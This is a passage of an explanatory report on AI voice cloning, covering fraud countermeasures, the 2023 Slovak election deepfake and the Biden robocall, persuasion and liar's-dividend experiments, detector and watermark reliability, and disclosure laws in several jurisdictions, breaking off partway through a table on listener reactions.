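Someone who receives an urgent request can hang up and call the person or organisation back. The FTC advises people who get a demand for unpaid tolls to contact the toll agency through a phone number or website they know is real, not through the details in the message. The same method works when a caller claims to be a relative or manager. The professor Arshad interviewed recommends that families agree on a safe word. Companies can require a second person to approve payments, so that deceiving one employee isn't enough.

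Fraudsters try to get around these checks. In the alleged $129 million scheme, the supposed chief executive asked for confidentiality, which discourages an employee from consulting a colleague. The false lawyer then provided what looked like independent confirmation. An employee should therefore take the call-back number from the company's own records, and the caller must not be able to choose the second approver. In a kidnapping hoax, the caller may keep the parent on the line for hours, so someone else may have to phone the child. A safe word can fail if a relative forgets it or the caller claims that the relative can't speak, but someone can still call the relative's usual number.

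The evidence that such checks work is mostly indirect. UK Finance suggests that public campaigns and warnings during payments probably explain the fall in police and bank impersonation. It adds that confirmation of payee, which compares the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account, may also help stop redirected payments. These measures work the same way whether the caller's voice is real or synthetic. But there was no comparison group for the fall in impersonation, and some criminals may have moved to other frauds. Losses to investment scams rose by 40% in 2025, to £221.5 million, and warnings are less effective against them because victims trust the people they are paying.

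The Banking Protocol, a British scheme, trains bank branch staff to recognise customers who may be victims of fraud and to call the police. In 2025, staff made 12,034 emergency calls, which led to 136 arrests and, by UK Finance's count, prevented losses of £58.8 million. The staff never hear the fraudster, so the quality of a voice clone doesn't affect them directly, though it may make the customer harder to convince.

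Neither set of figures isolates the effect of call-backs, safe words or second approvers. Researchers could test a call-back rule by sending staged payment requests to companies with and without one and counting how many employees try to pay.

A company can also use a detector to decide which callers to call back. Suppose a call-back costs £5 in staff time and a successful fraud costs £28,000, about the average for chief executive fraud in Britain. If 1 call in 10,000 is a clone that would otherwise succeed, calling everyone back saves only £2.80 per call, less than it costs. Calling back only when the detector with the 5% false alarm rate raises an alarm saves about £53 per alarm, even with more than 500 false alarms for each correct one. For payment requests, calling everyone back is worthwhile without a detector if more than about 1 request in 5,600 is fraudulent.

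## Disinformation and doubt about genuine recordings

A voter who hears a leaked recording of a politician has to rely on journalists, fact-checkers and the people supposedly recorded to verify it, and they may need hours to respond. An employee who doubts a caller, by contrast, can phone back on a known number. A fake conversation circulated as a leaked recording two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, although it probably didn't decide the result. In experiments, fabricated recordings sometimes damage politicians, but not consistently more than fabricated text does. Politicians can also gain by claiming that a genuine recording is fake.

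### The Slovak recording of September 2023

The fake was a video of 2 minutes and 13 seconds that showed still photographs of two people while they seemed to talk privately on the soundtrack. The voices imitated Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper Denník N. The false Šimečka described buying votes in Roma settlements, and the false Tódová asked how she would receive her own bribe. Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, reports that the sound was poor and the speech was subtitled.

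The video spread within a few hours on September 28. Most of these times come from International Press Institute's *Fake voices of Europe*:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:04 | Someone creates the video file, according to its metadata |
| 12:05 | Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, posts it on Telegram |
| 15:05 | Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posts it on Facebook |
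| 15:45 | The news agency AFP, which checks facts for Facebook, starts examining it |
| 15:58 | Denník N calls it a hoax |
| 16:41 | Slovak police warn of manipulated recordings |
| 21:51 | AFP publishes its analysis |

Harabin had forwarded the video from a private account called "Gabika Ha", and it has not been traced further back. The Telegram post drew about 13,000 views and Marček's posts about 50,000. An AFP fact-checker put the total at more than 100,000, but nobody could count the copies people sent by email or private message.

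Slovakia's election rules require the media and politicians to stay silent about the election for the last 48 hours before the vote. This made the fake harder to rebut, but Denník N responded within an hour of the Facebook post, and AFP published its findings that evening, about six hours after it began. Facebook then labelled Marček's copy as false but left it up. Meta's rule against manipulated media covered only video edited to change a person's words, according to Vumetric's *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia* (2023), so it didn't apply to a fake soundtrack over photographs.

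Nobody has publicly established who made the recording. On the same day, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of trying to secure a victory for Progressive Slovakia. The head of the Slovak interior ministry's centre for hybrid threats saw similarities between the two stories but couldn't prove a connection. In January 2024, a prosecutor refused to investigate the fake, but had agreed to by March, according to Women Press Freedom's *Deepfake Audio Clip Aims to Manipulate Voters and Discredit Journalist Monika Tódová* (2023), a page updated that month.

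### Did the recording change the result?

Robert Fico's party, Smer, won with 22.9% of the vote, and Progressive Slovakia came second with just under 18%. Exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia ahead, and some commentators took the reversal as a sign that the fake had swung the election. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, suggest instead that distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters.

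The exit polls are also poor evidence of the fake recording's effect because they questioned people who had just voted. Anyone whose vote the recording had changed two days earlier would have reported the changed vote, so the gap between the polls and the count reflects polling error.

The gap between the parties is also evidence against a decisive effect. Slovaks cast about three million votes, so the five-point gap was about 150,000 votes. Each person who switches from one party to the other changes the gap by two votes, so the fake would have had to move about 75,000 people from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. It had little more than 100,000 counted views, some of them repeats, so 75,000 people would be a very large share of its audience.

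The fake could still have had a smaller effect by keeping some of Šimečka's supporters at home or bringing out more of Fico's. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues for the second but describes its own analysis as speculative. Tomáš Valášek, vice-president of Progressive Slovakia, said the party's own analysis showed it doing better among undecided voters in the last days, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. His statement deserves some weight because the losing side had little reason to play down a dirty trick.

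De Nadal and Jančárik also note that only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and that more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. The recording therefore matched what many listeners already suspected, which makes its separate effect even harder to measure.

### Why a forger might stage a private conversation

A fake private conversation has some advantages over a fake speech, though most of the support for this comes from argument rather than experiment. Listeners expect a secret recording to sound bad. The translated transcript of the Slovak fake, for example, has gaps where the words were unclear, which would have looked suspicious in a studio recording. Noise also makes fakes harder for software to locate, as in the SPADE tests described earlier.

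Poor sound may matter even more to human listeners. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, asked 501 people to judge speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, half of them fabricated. Participants were right 57% of the time from a transcript, 81% from audio and 86% from video with sound, so they relied more on how the politicians spoke than on what they said. Listeners to a muffled clip with subtitles probably have to rely more on the words, as transcript readers did, but the researchers didn't test degraded sound.

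Those fakes used voice actors. In a later experiment, 302 participants detected 83% of improved videos with an actor's voice and 72% of those with text-to-speech audio. The software dated from 2023 and the voices were two of the best known in the world, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

A fake private conversation is also harder to disprove because there is no public original. A politician's speech usually has an audience and often other recordings, so a journalist can check a suspicious clip against them. The only witnesses to a private call may be the two people it incriminates, and many listeners will expect them to deny it.

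The two voices can also seem to confirm each other. In the Slovak fake, the voice imitating Tódová asks about the vote-buying as if it were common knowledge, and the voice imitating Šimečka fills in the details. Because neither speaker addresses the listener, the listener may be less wary of being persuaded.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from marketing. In *More Voices Persuade*, Chang, Mukherjee and Chattopadhyay (2023) analysed more than 11,000 crowdfunding videos and 1,600 video advertisements, and ran two experiments with over 1,800 participants. Messages were more persuasive when several narrators took turns, though the narrators weren't talking to each other. The researchers attribute the effect to greater attention, not to one voice corroborating another.

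A forger also has more to get wrong in a conversation, because it needs two convincing clones and either person may be able to disprove it. Tódová said the Slovak conversation was so stupid that she just laughed. The transcript has 16 strictly alternating turns, averaging about eight seconds each. It has no backchannels, but this is only weak evidence of forgery because transcribers often leave them out.

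### The New Hampshire robocall

Other political fakes use a single voice. On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in which a voice like Biden's encouraged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted creating the calls, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025), so their origin was much clearer than that of the Slovak recording.

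The legal consequences were mixed. The Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) imposed a $6 million penalty under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which covers misleading caller information whether or not a voice is synthetic. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million (WBUR, 2024).

In June 2025, a jury acquitted Kramer of 11 charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. The defence argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden wasn't a declared candidate in the primary, according to the Nashua Telegraph's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). Kramer has said he won't pay the federal penalty.

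Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) found in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* that only a fraction of political deepfakes are deceptive, so cases like these are not typical. A large volume of synthetic audio is not evidence of deception either. According to Rettberg, one company was making 3,000 podcast episodes a week by late 2025 to sell advertising.

### Experiments on persuasion

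For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) had an undergraduate make fakes about two Irish politicians with tools available online. The 443 participants heard, watched or read about an invented scandal. Hedrih (2025) reports in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* that 6% of people who read the text later falsely remembered the scandal, compared with 14% for audio or ordinary video and 25% for video made with a paid service.

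The effect on voting depended on the politician. Hedrih reports that audio reduced people's willingness to vote for Simon Harris by 31% and the paid-service video reduced it by 23%, while the fakes about Mary Lou McDonald had no effect on voting. The paper's abstract gives a maximum reduction of 20%, so the exact size of the reduction is uncertain. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the deepfake videos were not consistently more effective than text.

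When asked to pick out false stories, 76% to 78% of participants identified the fake, but 33% also called a true story false. Those rates give a d-prime of about 1.2. Many people could therefore spot the fake when prompted to look for one, but social media users normally see stories without that prompt.

Experiments on video have had mixed results on whether the medium matters. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found fake video about as credible as the same misinformation in text or audio. Their 5,724 respondents took part in autumn 2020, so the fakes were crude by current standards. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested 2,085 people and found that fake scandal videos damaged an innocent politician's reputation, while text alone did not. Conventionally edited videos did as much harm as AI-generated ones, which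 suggests that better synthesis doesn't always make a fake more effective.

Identifying a fake may not undo the damage. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which support for the targeted politicians fell even among viewers who suspected the footage was fake. Fact-checks reduced the harm in Dan's study, but they didn't remove all of it in the experiment Petrova describes. If the same holds for audio, Facebook's label on the Slovak recording would have reduced the damage but not eliminated it.

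Audio disinformation may have an advantage over video because it gives people no face to inspect. In *Sounding Trustworthy* (2025), 150 participants rated AI-generated political audio as more trustworthy than AI-generated video or images. The sample was small, and greater trust in a clip does not necessarily change how people vote.

*Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies published by April 2024 and judged the evidence inconclusive. Many of the experiments didn't compare deepfakes with false text, so they couldn't show whether deepfakes manipulate people more than text does. Most experiments also show people a fake only once or twice, whereas a real campaign can repeat it for weeks.

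### Voices that resemble the listener's

A voice might also persuade people without imitating anyone they know. The University of Cincinnati's *How AI voice cloning, similar voices increase persuasion* describes Kimberly Hyun's research on timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices with the same pitch and volume. Hyun's team used software to compare the timbre of entrepreneurs and investors on the television programme *Shark Tank*, and found that entrepreneurs were more persuasive when they sounded more like the investors. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, where the researchers had no recordings of the backers, campaigns did better when the speaker's voice was closer to the average.

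Television pitches and crowdfunding campaigns differ in many other ways, so the four experiments with advertisements are better evidence of cause. Participants in those experiments put more trust in voices similar to their own. Hyun told Nautilus, in *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), that none of the AI voices sounded exactly like the participant and that a closer copy might seem creepy. An earlier version of the research, Hyun's *A Threat or a Promise?*, found a weaker effect on Kickstarter when a campaign had a staff endorsement.

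This research is about advertising and voices that resemble the listener's. It doesn't show that a clone of a politician is persuasive, because people recognise a famous voice and already have opinions about its owner. It is more relevant to recordings of unknown speakers, such as a supposed election worker describing fraud, where listeners have little besides the voice to judge by. Even that application is a guess, because the participants didn't judge political claims.

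### Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

If convincing fakes exist, a person caught on a real recording can claim that it is fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend" in 2019. The claim doesn't depend on recent technology. In 2017 Jim Fouts, an American mayor, dismissed recordings of derogatory remarks about women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that they were genuine.

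People also mistake genuine recordings for fakes without any encouragement from the person recorded. In a study of Twitter posts about the war in Ukraine, cited by Ching and colleagues, the most common kind of misinformation about deepfakes was users calling real media fake. In the 2026 edition of the online game described earlier, listeners wrongly flagged 35.9% of genuine clips as fake.

People can also call a deception a "deepfake" when it may have involved no AI. In June 2022, the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna each reported a deepfake video call from someone posing as the mayor of Kyiv. *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* notes that the caller may have reused real video clips, and that two Russian comedians claimed responsibility without explaining their method. The pair had earlier fooled politicians with make-up and careful camera angles.

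Schiff and colleagues tested whether false denials work in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal, and some then read a statement in which the politician called the story misinformation. In one experiment with written reports, 44% of participants who read no denial said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read one, according to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*. The denials mostly failed when participants had seen the scandal on video.

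Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, got a different result for video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring words in a speech, along with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the clip was a deepfake.

| | After the deepfake claim | After an apology |
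|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, first politician (1–7) | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Leadership ability, second politician (1–7) | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Belief that the clip was manipulated, first politician (1–7) | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Belief that the clip was manipulated, second politician (1–7) | 4.1 | 3.3 |

The false claim clearly worked better than the apology. But the study had no group in which the politician said nothing, so the difference may come partly from the harm done by admitting to being drunk at work. The researchers' analysis supports this, since only 0.20 points of the average 1.22-point gain in perceived leadership, about a sixth, came through a stronger belief that the video was fake.

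On the manipulation scale, 4 means "undecided", so the apology column shows that participants were on average unsure whether the first politician's genuine video had been manipulated, even after reading an apology for what it showed.

Grohmann and colleagues suggest that familiarity explains why the earlier experiments found less effect with video. Many Americans already knew some of those clips, whereas few Germans would have known these politicians. A newly leaked recording would also be unfamiliar, so the German experiment is the closer model in that respect. Neither team tested audio alone. A denial might work better against audio because listeners can't see the speaker, but this would need to be tested.

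### Examining a disputed recording

AFP's check of the Slovak fake included denials from both people supposedly recorded. Its fact-checker, Robert Barca, also consulted specialists in technology, social platforms and hybrid threats, and marked the passages where the intonation and melody sounded unnatural. Barca knew of no affordable and reliable software for detecting AI-generated audio. Josef Šlerka, a data analyst, also judged the clip inauthentic but couldn't tell whether its maker had converted a recorded performance or generated the voices another way.

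The file's metadata gave only the video's creation time, and the soundtrack could have been older. Journalists had to trace the video's spread from posts on Telegram and Facebook.

Detectors have improved since 2023, but two detectors can still classify the same recording differently. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, LFCC-LCNN flagged 46.6% of genuine two-speaker conversations as synthetic, while wav2vec 2.0 flagged 2.2%. The two must therefore have classified at least 44% of the genuine conversations differently.

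A newsroom that treated each detector as one vote would call such a disagreement a tie. The published error rates allow a better reading. Suppose that LFCC-LCNN calls a disputed conversation synthetic and wav2vec 2.0 calls it real. Each answer has a likelihood ratio, its probability for a synthetic clip divided by its probability for a genuine one. If the detectors' errors are independent, the ratios multiply:

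(92.8% / 46.6%) × (17.5% / 97.8%) ≈ 2.0 × 0.18 ≈ 0.36

Together, the two results favour "genuine" by nearly three to one, because an alarm from LFCC-LCNN is weak evidence of a fake. Someone who began with even odds would now put the chance of a fake at about 26%, which is far too uncertain to publish as a finding either way.

The calculation also assumes that the disputed clip resembles the test clips, which is often untrue. Detectors generally do worse on social media audio than on laboratory recordings. *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences* (Gris, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors also struggle with Brazilian political speech, and that the generator and the extent of the alteration affected results more than the speaker's demographic group did.

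Trained listeners don't remove the need for this caution, since individual forensic examiners in the November 2026 test made opposite errors. A second examiner is therefore worth consulting, preferably one who doesn't know the first examiner's verdict.

Evidence beyond the sound itself can be more decisive. The person who made a genuine recording may be able to provide the original file and the device, and someone falsely accused may be able to prove they were elsewhere at the time. Anonymous leaks usually come without the original file or device, and an alibi is hard to establish when the recording has no stated date or place.

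Proving that a recording is genuine is also harder than proving that one is fake. A clear trace of synthesis can show that a clip is fake, but finding no trace doesn't prove that it is real, because the generator may be new or compression may have hidden its flaws. Michael Colborne, a journalist at the investigative group Bellingcat, told Kőváry Sólymos that people already reject material as AI-made with no proof. A politician who does so can exploit the doubt that remains even after a careful examination.

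## Watermarks, labels and legal duties to disclose

Disputes over recordings would be easier to settle if synthetic audio carried proof of its origin. A generator can add that proof when it makes a clip, either as a *watermark* (an inaudible signal that software can recognise later) or as a signed record attached to the file. In 2026 tests, leading watermarks nearly always survived MP3 compression but often disappeared when the audio was processed with neural codecs. Even with perfect watermarks, an unmarked clip may still be synthetic. The European Union, China, India and California now require many generators to mark their output, but their rules differ on whether anyone has to tell listeners that the audio is synthetic.

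### How software embeds and reads a watermark

The simplest watermark is a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each audio sample. The generator adds a very faint copy of it to the speech:

marked sample = original sample + strength × pattern value

Software that knows the pattern reads the mark by multiplying each sample by its pattern value and averaging the results. The positive and negative products nearly cancel out in unmarked speech, but in marked speech the average is close to the mark's strength, because each pattern value multiplied by itself is 1.

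Short clips are harder to check for a watermark than long ones. Suppose the speech samples have a typical size of 1 and the watermark has a strength of 0.01. If the samples were independent, chance alone would move the average by about 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. For one second of speech at 16,000 samples a second, that is 0.008, almost as large as the watermark. For ten seconds it is 0.0025, so the watermark is four times the chance variation, a d-prime of 4.

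AudioSeal, which Meta released in 2024, replaces the fixed pattern with one that a neural network creates for each recording. According to *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026), the network generates a watermark signal that the software adds to the waveform. A second network then estimates whether each sample contains the mark. Meta trained the two networks together, altering the marked speech before the second network received it, for example by compressing it, so that the first learned to produce signals the second could still detect. Because the second network checks every sample, it can locate a marked sentence within an otherwise genuine recording. The signal can also carry a 16-bit message, which is enough to distinguish 65,536 generators or versions but not to number every clip.

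Google's SynthID converts the waveform into a spectrogram, adds the watermark to it and converts it back into sound. Google uses SynthID on NotebookLM's podcasts. When the company announced the audio version in 2023, it said the mark was designed to survive noise, MP3 compression and changes in speed, but gave no error rates. AudioSeal's code is public, so outside researchers can measure its errors.

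### What a signed record adds

A provenance record can hold much more information than a watermark can, including the date, the software and a list of edits. The best-known format is C2PA, which companies present to the public as Content Credentials. The software calculates a hash, a short code that depends on everything in the file, and puts it in the record with the other details. It then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature and recalculate the hash. If a single audio sample has changed, the two hashes won't match.

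A recording device can sign genuine audio in the same way, which gives an honest speaker some protection against false claims that a recording is fake. A journalist who signed an interview when recording it could later show that the file was unaltered. But the signature doesn't prove that the voices were human, since someone could play synthetic speech to the device.

The record is also easy to lose, because it is attached to the file and isn't part of the sound. Many programs leave it out when they save audio in a new format. A telephone call transmits only the sound, and recording a clip from a loudspeaker creates a new file without the record.

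### Compression, telephone lines and re-recording

*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) compares AudioSeal with the older WavMark and the researchers' own DeltaMark. The table shows how often software still detected the watermark after processing. DAC is a neural codec, tested at three settings.

| Processing | AudioSeal | WavMark | DeltaMark |
|---|---|---|---|
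| MP3, 32 kilobits a second | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |
| AAC, 64 kilobits a second | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DAC, highest setting | 91.0% | 0% | 99.5% |
| DAC, middle setting | 76.7% | 0% | 98.7% |
| DAC, lowest setting | 55.2% | 0% | 96.5% |
| A different neural codec | 0% | 0% | 6.9% |

DeltaMark falsely detected a mark in 0.2% to 1.0% of unmarked clips, while the other two systems raised no false alarms. If 1 MP3 file in 100 had the mark, only about 63% of DeltaMark's alarms would be correct. Some of its higher detection rate may come from a looser threshold.

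Neural codecs can discard an inaudible watermark without audibly changing the speech. AudioSeal's training included one neural codec, which may explain why its watermark often survives DAC.

*Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) also found that AudioSeal survived DAC but failed after four other neural codecs. It reports that WavMark survived DAC too, which contradicts the zeros in the table. The two tests may have used different settings, so a claim that a watermark "survives compression" means little unless it specifies the codec and its setting.

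These figures cover telephone calls and re-recordings less well. Telephone lines usually compress speech with a conventional codec, not a neural one. *NeuMark* (2026) found AudioSeal highly competitive under conventional signal processing, which is encouraging for calls, but every method had difficulty with speed changes because they shift the mark in time. Re-recording from a loudspeaker adds room echo and noise. The watermarks developed in *Cross-Codec* coped moderately well with noise and filtering, but echo remained a problem, so the 100% rate for MP3 does not show how well a watermark survives when a clip is played aloud and recorded again.

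### What a missing watermark means

A watermark is good evidence that a clip is synthetic. Its absence is much weaker evidence that the clip is genuine. Suppose half of the clips a newsroom checks are synthetic, 60% of those had a watermark when they were made, and software finds 90% of the watermarks. It will find one in 54% of the synthetic clips and nothing in the other 46%. If it never raises a false alarm, the chance that a clip with no detected mark is synthetic is

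0.46 / (0.46 + 1) ≈ 32%

The newsroom's check has lowered the chance that the clip is fake from 50% to 32%, which is useful but far from proof. If the fakes come from people who avoid generators that add watermarks, perhaps only 5% of them have one, and the chance falls only to 49%.

### Who must disclose what, and from when

The main rules that apply to synthetic audio are:

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | From |
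|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | providers of AI systems that talk to people | make sure people know they are dealing with AI | August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | providers of generators | mark output so that software can recognise it | August 2, 2026 (December 2 for older generators) |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | deployers | disclose deep fakes | August 2, 2026 |
| US telephone law, under the FCC's 2024 ruling | callers | get consent and identify the caller | February 8, 2024 |
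| California, Assembly Bill 2905 | callers with prerecorded messages | have a person announce an artificial voice | January 1, 2025 |
| California AI Transparency Act | generators with over a million monthly users | add a hidden mark and offer a free detection tool | August 2, 2026 |
| China's labelling measures | generators, platforms and uploaders | add a label people can notice, and metadata | September 1, 2025 |
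| India's amended IT rules | generation services and platforms | add a spoken notice and metadata | February 20, 2026 |

**European Union.** A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for something other than a personal, non-professional activity. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a website or broadcaster that only passes on other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer. The guidelines encourage such companies to preserve marks but are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the EU's AI Act.

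The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, delayed the marking duty until December 2, 2026, but only for generators already on the market before August 2. New generators had to comply from August 2, when the duties on AI conversations and deep fakes also began. The law firm Paul, Weiss mentions a further date of February 2, 2027, for making watermark detection work across systems. The regulation's transitional clause on marking contains only the December date, so it gives no basis for treating the February date as a general extension.

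Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The maximum for smaller companies is the lower of the two. Content published before the duties began needs no label.

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission, and those that haven't must convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate. The code's drafters concluded that no single marking technique can meet all the Act's requirements for content that may circulate online. They therefore expect at least two layers of marking for most content, beginning with signed, timestamped metadata, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Telephone calls don't carry that metadata, so the other layer matters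 more for speech sent by phone.

**United States.** Eighteen days after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issued a ruling confirming that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's limits on "artificial or prerecorded" voices cover AI-generated voices. Callers generally need the recipient's prior consent, and the message must identify who is responsible for the call. Neither requirement obliges the caller to reveal that the voice is synthetic. District courts could also reject the FCC's ruling, because the Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that they don't have to follow the agency's interpretation of the Act.

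**California.** Assembly Bill 2905 applies to equipment that dials numbers and plays prerecorded messages. A live person must introduce the message, ask whether the recipient agrees to hear it and disclose any use of an artificial voice. The AI Transparency Act (Senate Bill 942) covers large public generators of images, video and audio. Their output must carry hidden marks that identify the provider, the system, the time of creation and the individual item. The provider must also offer users a label that people can perceive, but users may decline it. A 2025 amendment, Assembly Bill 853, moved the act's start date from January to August 2026. From January 2027, the amendment also requires large platforms to show users any standard provenance data they find.

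China's labelling measures require both a label people can notice and a hidden one in the file's metadata. For audio, the noticeable label can be a spoken statement, a rhythmic sound or a notice beside the player. The accompanying national standard sets the rhythm as short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". Platforms have to check uploads for metadata and label them as synthetic, possibly synthetic or suspected to be synthetic, depending on the evidence. People who upload synthetic content must declare it, and the measures prohibit forging labels or maliciously deleting them.

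India's February 2026 amendment covers synthetic audio that seems real and portrays a person or event in a way people would probably mistake for the real thing. Services that create such audio must open it with a prominent spoken notice and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata. Large social media platforms must ask uploaders whether content is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. The final rules dropped an earlier draft's requirement that the notice fill the first tenth of an audio clip.

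### A voice agent telephones a customer

Suppose an insurer uses a speech-to-speech system to call customers about renewing their policies. In the EU, the system must tell the customer at the start that it is an AI. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that the Commission's guidelines accept a spoken statement but not a vague reference to an "assistant" or a disclosure buried in the terms and conditions. An agent that acts autonomously must also state whom it represents. "This is an AI system calling on behalf of your insurer" would meet both requirements.

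The duty to disclose falls on the system's provider. An insurer that develops its own agent is the provider, but one that buys a finished product under the supplier's name is only a deployer. In that case, the supplier should build the disclosure into the product rather than rely on each customer to add it.

A provider does not have to state that a caller is artificial if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. In the video calls recorded by Barrington and colleagues, about one participant in five did not report recognising the AI agent within ten seconds, even though they could see its face. A provider that relied on poor sound quality to make the caller obviously artificial would also lose the exception whenever it improved the voice.

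It is less clear how the separate marking duty works on a call. The agent generates synthetic audio, so Article 50(2) may apply as well, but the customer's phone probably won't check for a watermark.

In the United States, the insurer needs consent to make the call and has to identify itself, but the federal ruling doesn't require the agent to reveal that it is artificial. The restriction on placing calls doesn't apply if the customer calls the insurer. It is less clear whether California's telephone law applies, because it was written for prerecorded messages and the agent composes each sentence during the call. If it does apply, a person has to introduce every call, which removes much of the reason to automate it.

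The Chinese and Indian rules mainly concern content that people create or share through online services. It is uncertain how far these rules apply to ordinary telephone calls, because a live call has no file to carry metadata and no upload for a platform to check.

### A podcast with two synthetic hosts

A company uploads its annual report to a podcast generator and publishes the resulting conversation. Under EU rules, the generator's provider must mark the audio. The company must tell listeners only if the podcast is a deep fake.

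The Act's definition, as PPC Land summarises it, covers AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. A podcast in the cloned voices of two real presenters clearly fits. Generic hosts such as NotebookLM's don't imitate anyone the listener could identify, so the company probably has no duty to disclose them, however human they sound. That conclusion is debatable if a stock voice closely resembles that of the actor who recorded it.

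Article 50(4) also requires disclosure of some AI-written text on matters of public interest, but only if the text is published. A company might therefore have to label the script if it published it as an article, but might not have to label a recording of generic voices reading the same words. Someone who generates a podcast for private study is not a deployer and has no duty to label it.

Required disclosure must reach listeners by the time they first hear the content. A spoken sentence at the beginning does this for a complete episode but not for a 20-second excerpt that somebody else posts. The guidelines suggest that deployers use contracts with distributors to keep labels in place, but those contracts can't bind a listener who shares a clip. The EU's set of icons won't help a listener who isn't looking at a screen.

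China's and India's rules require more direct disclosure to listeners. China requires a label in the sound or beside the player. India's definition includes voices that people would probably take for a natural person's, so generic hosts are likely to need the spoken notice. In California, a large generator must include the hidden mark, but the company can leave out any label a listener would notice.

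### A genuine interview with one synthetic sentence

An editor uses a voice clone to fill in the end of a sentence that a cough covered in a genuine interview. In another interview, the editor changes "I did not approve the contract" to "I approved the contract". Both recordings are partial fakes and could be equally hard to detect, but the law may treat them differently.

The EU's marking duty has an exception for systems that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the material or its meaning. An edit that reverses a speaker's denial doesn't qualify. The edited sentence also sounds like a real person and would appear authentic, so the deployer must disclose it as a deep fake. A repair that fills in missing words may qualify if other evidence, such as a recording from a second microphone, confirms what the speaker said. If the editor guessed the words, the case for the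 exception is much weaker.

The provider's duty to mark synthetic content has an exception for assistive editing, but the deployer's duty to disclose deep fakes does not. An editor who makes a harmless repair therefore has to rely on the definition of a deep fake, and could argue that the recording doesn't *falsely* appear authentic if the speaker really said those words. A cautious broadcaster would disclose the repair anyway, since doing so takes only one sentence in the introduction.

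India excludes good-faith editing that doesn't materially change the meaning, so the outcome is probably similar there. China's measures set no obvious minimum length, and the label may go at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle. California requires large generators to put a hidden mark in audio that their systems "created", but only to offer an optional label for audio "created or altered". A court might therefore exempt a mostly genuine interview from the hidden mark, although under the law that mark should also record when content was altered.

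Another difficulty is that a general label, such as "This interview contains AI-generated audio", is true of both recordings and doesn't show listeners which sentence to distrust. A watermark that software can locate within the recording, like AudioSeal's, could identify the sentence, although a few seconds would give the detector little audio to analyze. A signed list of edits would be more precise while it stayed with the file.

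### How listeners react to disclosure

In May and June 2026, Crowd React Media, part of the research company Harker Bos Group, tested how 1,326 American radio listeners aged 18 to 45 reacted to synthetic voices. The participants, who all listened at least weekly, heard either a professional actor or an AI voice read a station promotion and a Mother's Day reminder, and weren't told which. It is unclear who paid for the study, since neither Radio Ink's *Study* nor Radio Online's *Study* names an outside funder. Harker Bos Group has clients in radio, which gives it a commercial interest in the subject.

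Among those who heard the actor, 59% thought the voice was human, as did 55% of those who heard the AI. If everyone else answered "AI", the hit rate was 45% and the false alarm rate 41%, for a d-prime of about 0.10. That matches the result for ElevenLabs clones in the test by Lavan and colleagues. With about 660 people in each group, the four-point difference could easily be due to chance. The study used only one actor, so we can't tell from it how other voices would compare.

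The two versions also had nearly identical ratings for qualities such as credibility and likability. Only humour differed significantly, with 33% describing the actor as funny and 26% the AI. Larger differences appeared once participants learned which voice they had heard:

| After learning the truth | Heard the actor | Heard the AI |
|---|---|---|
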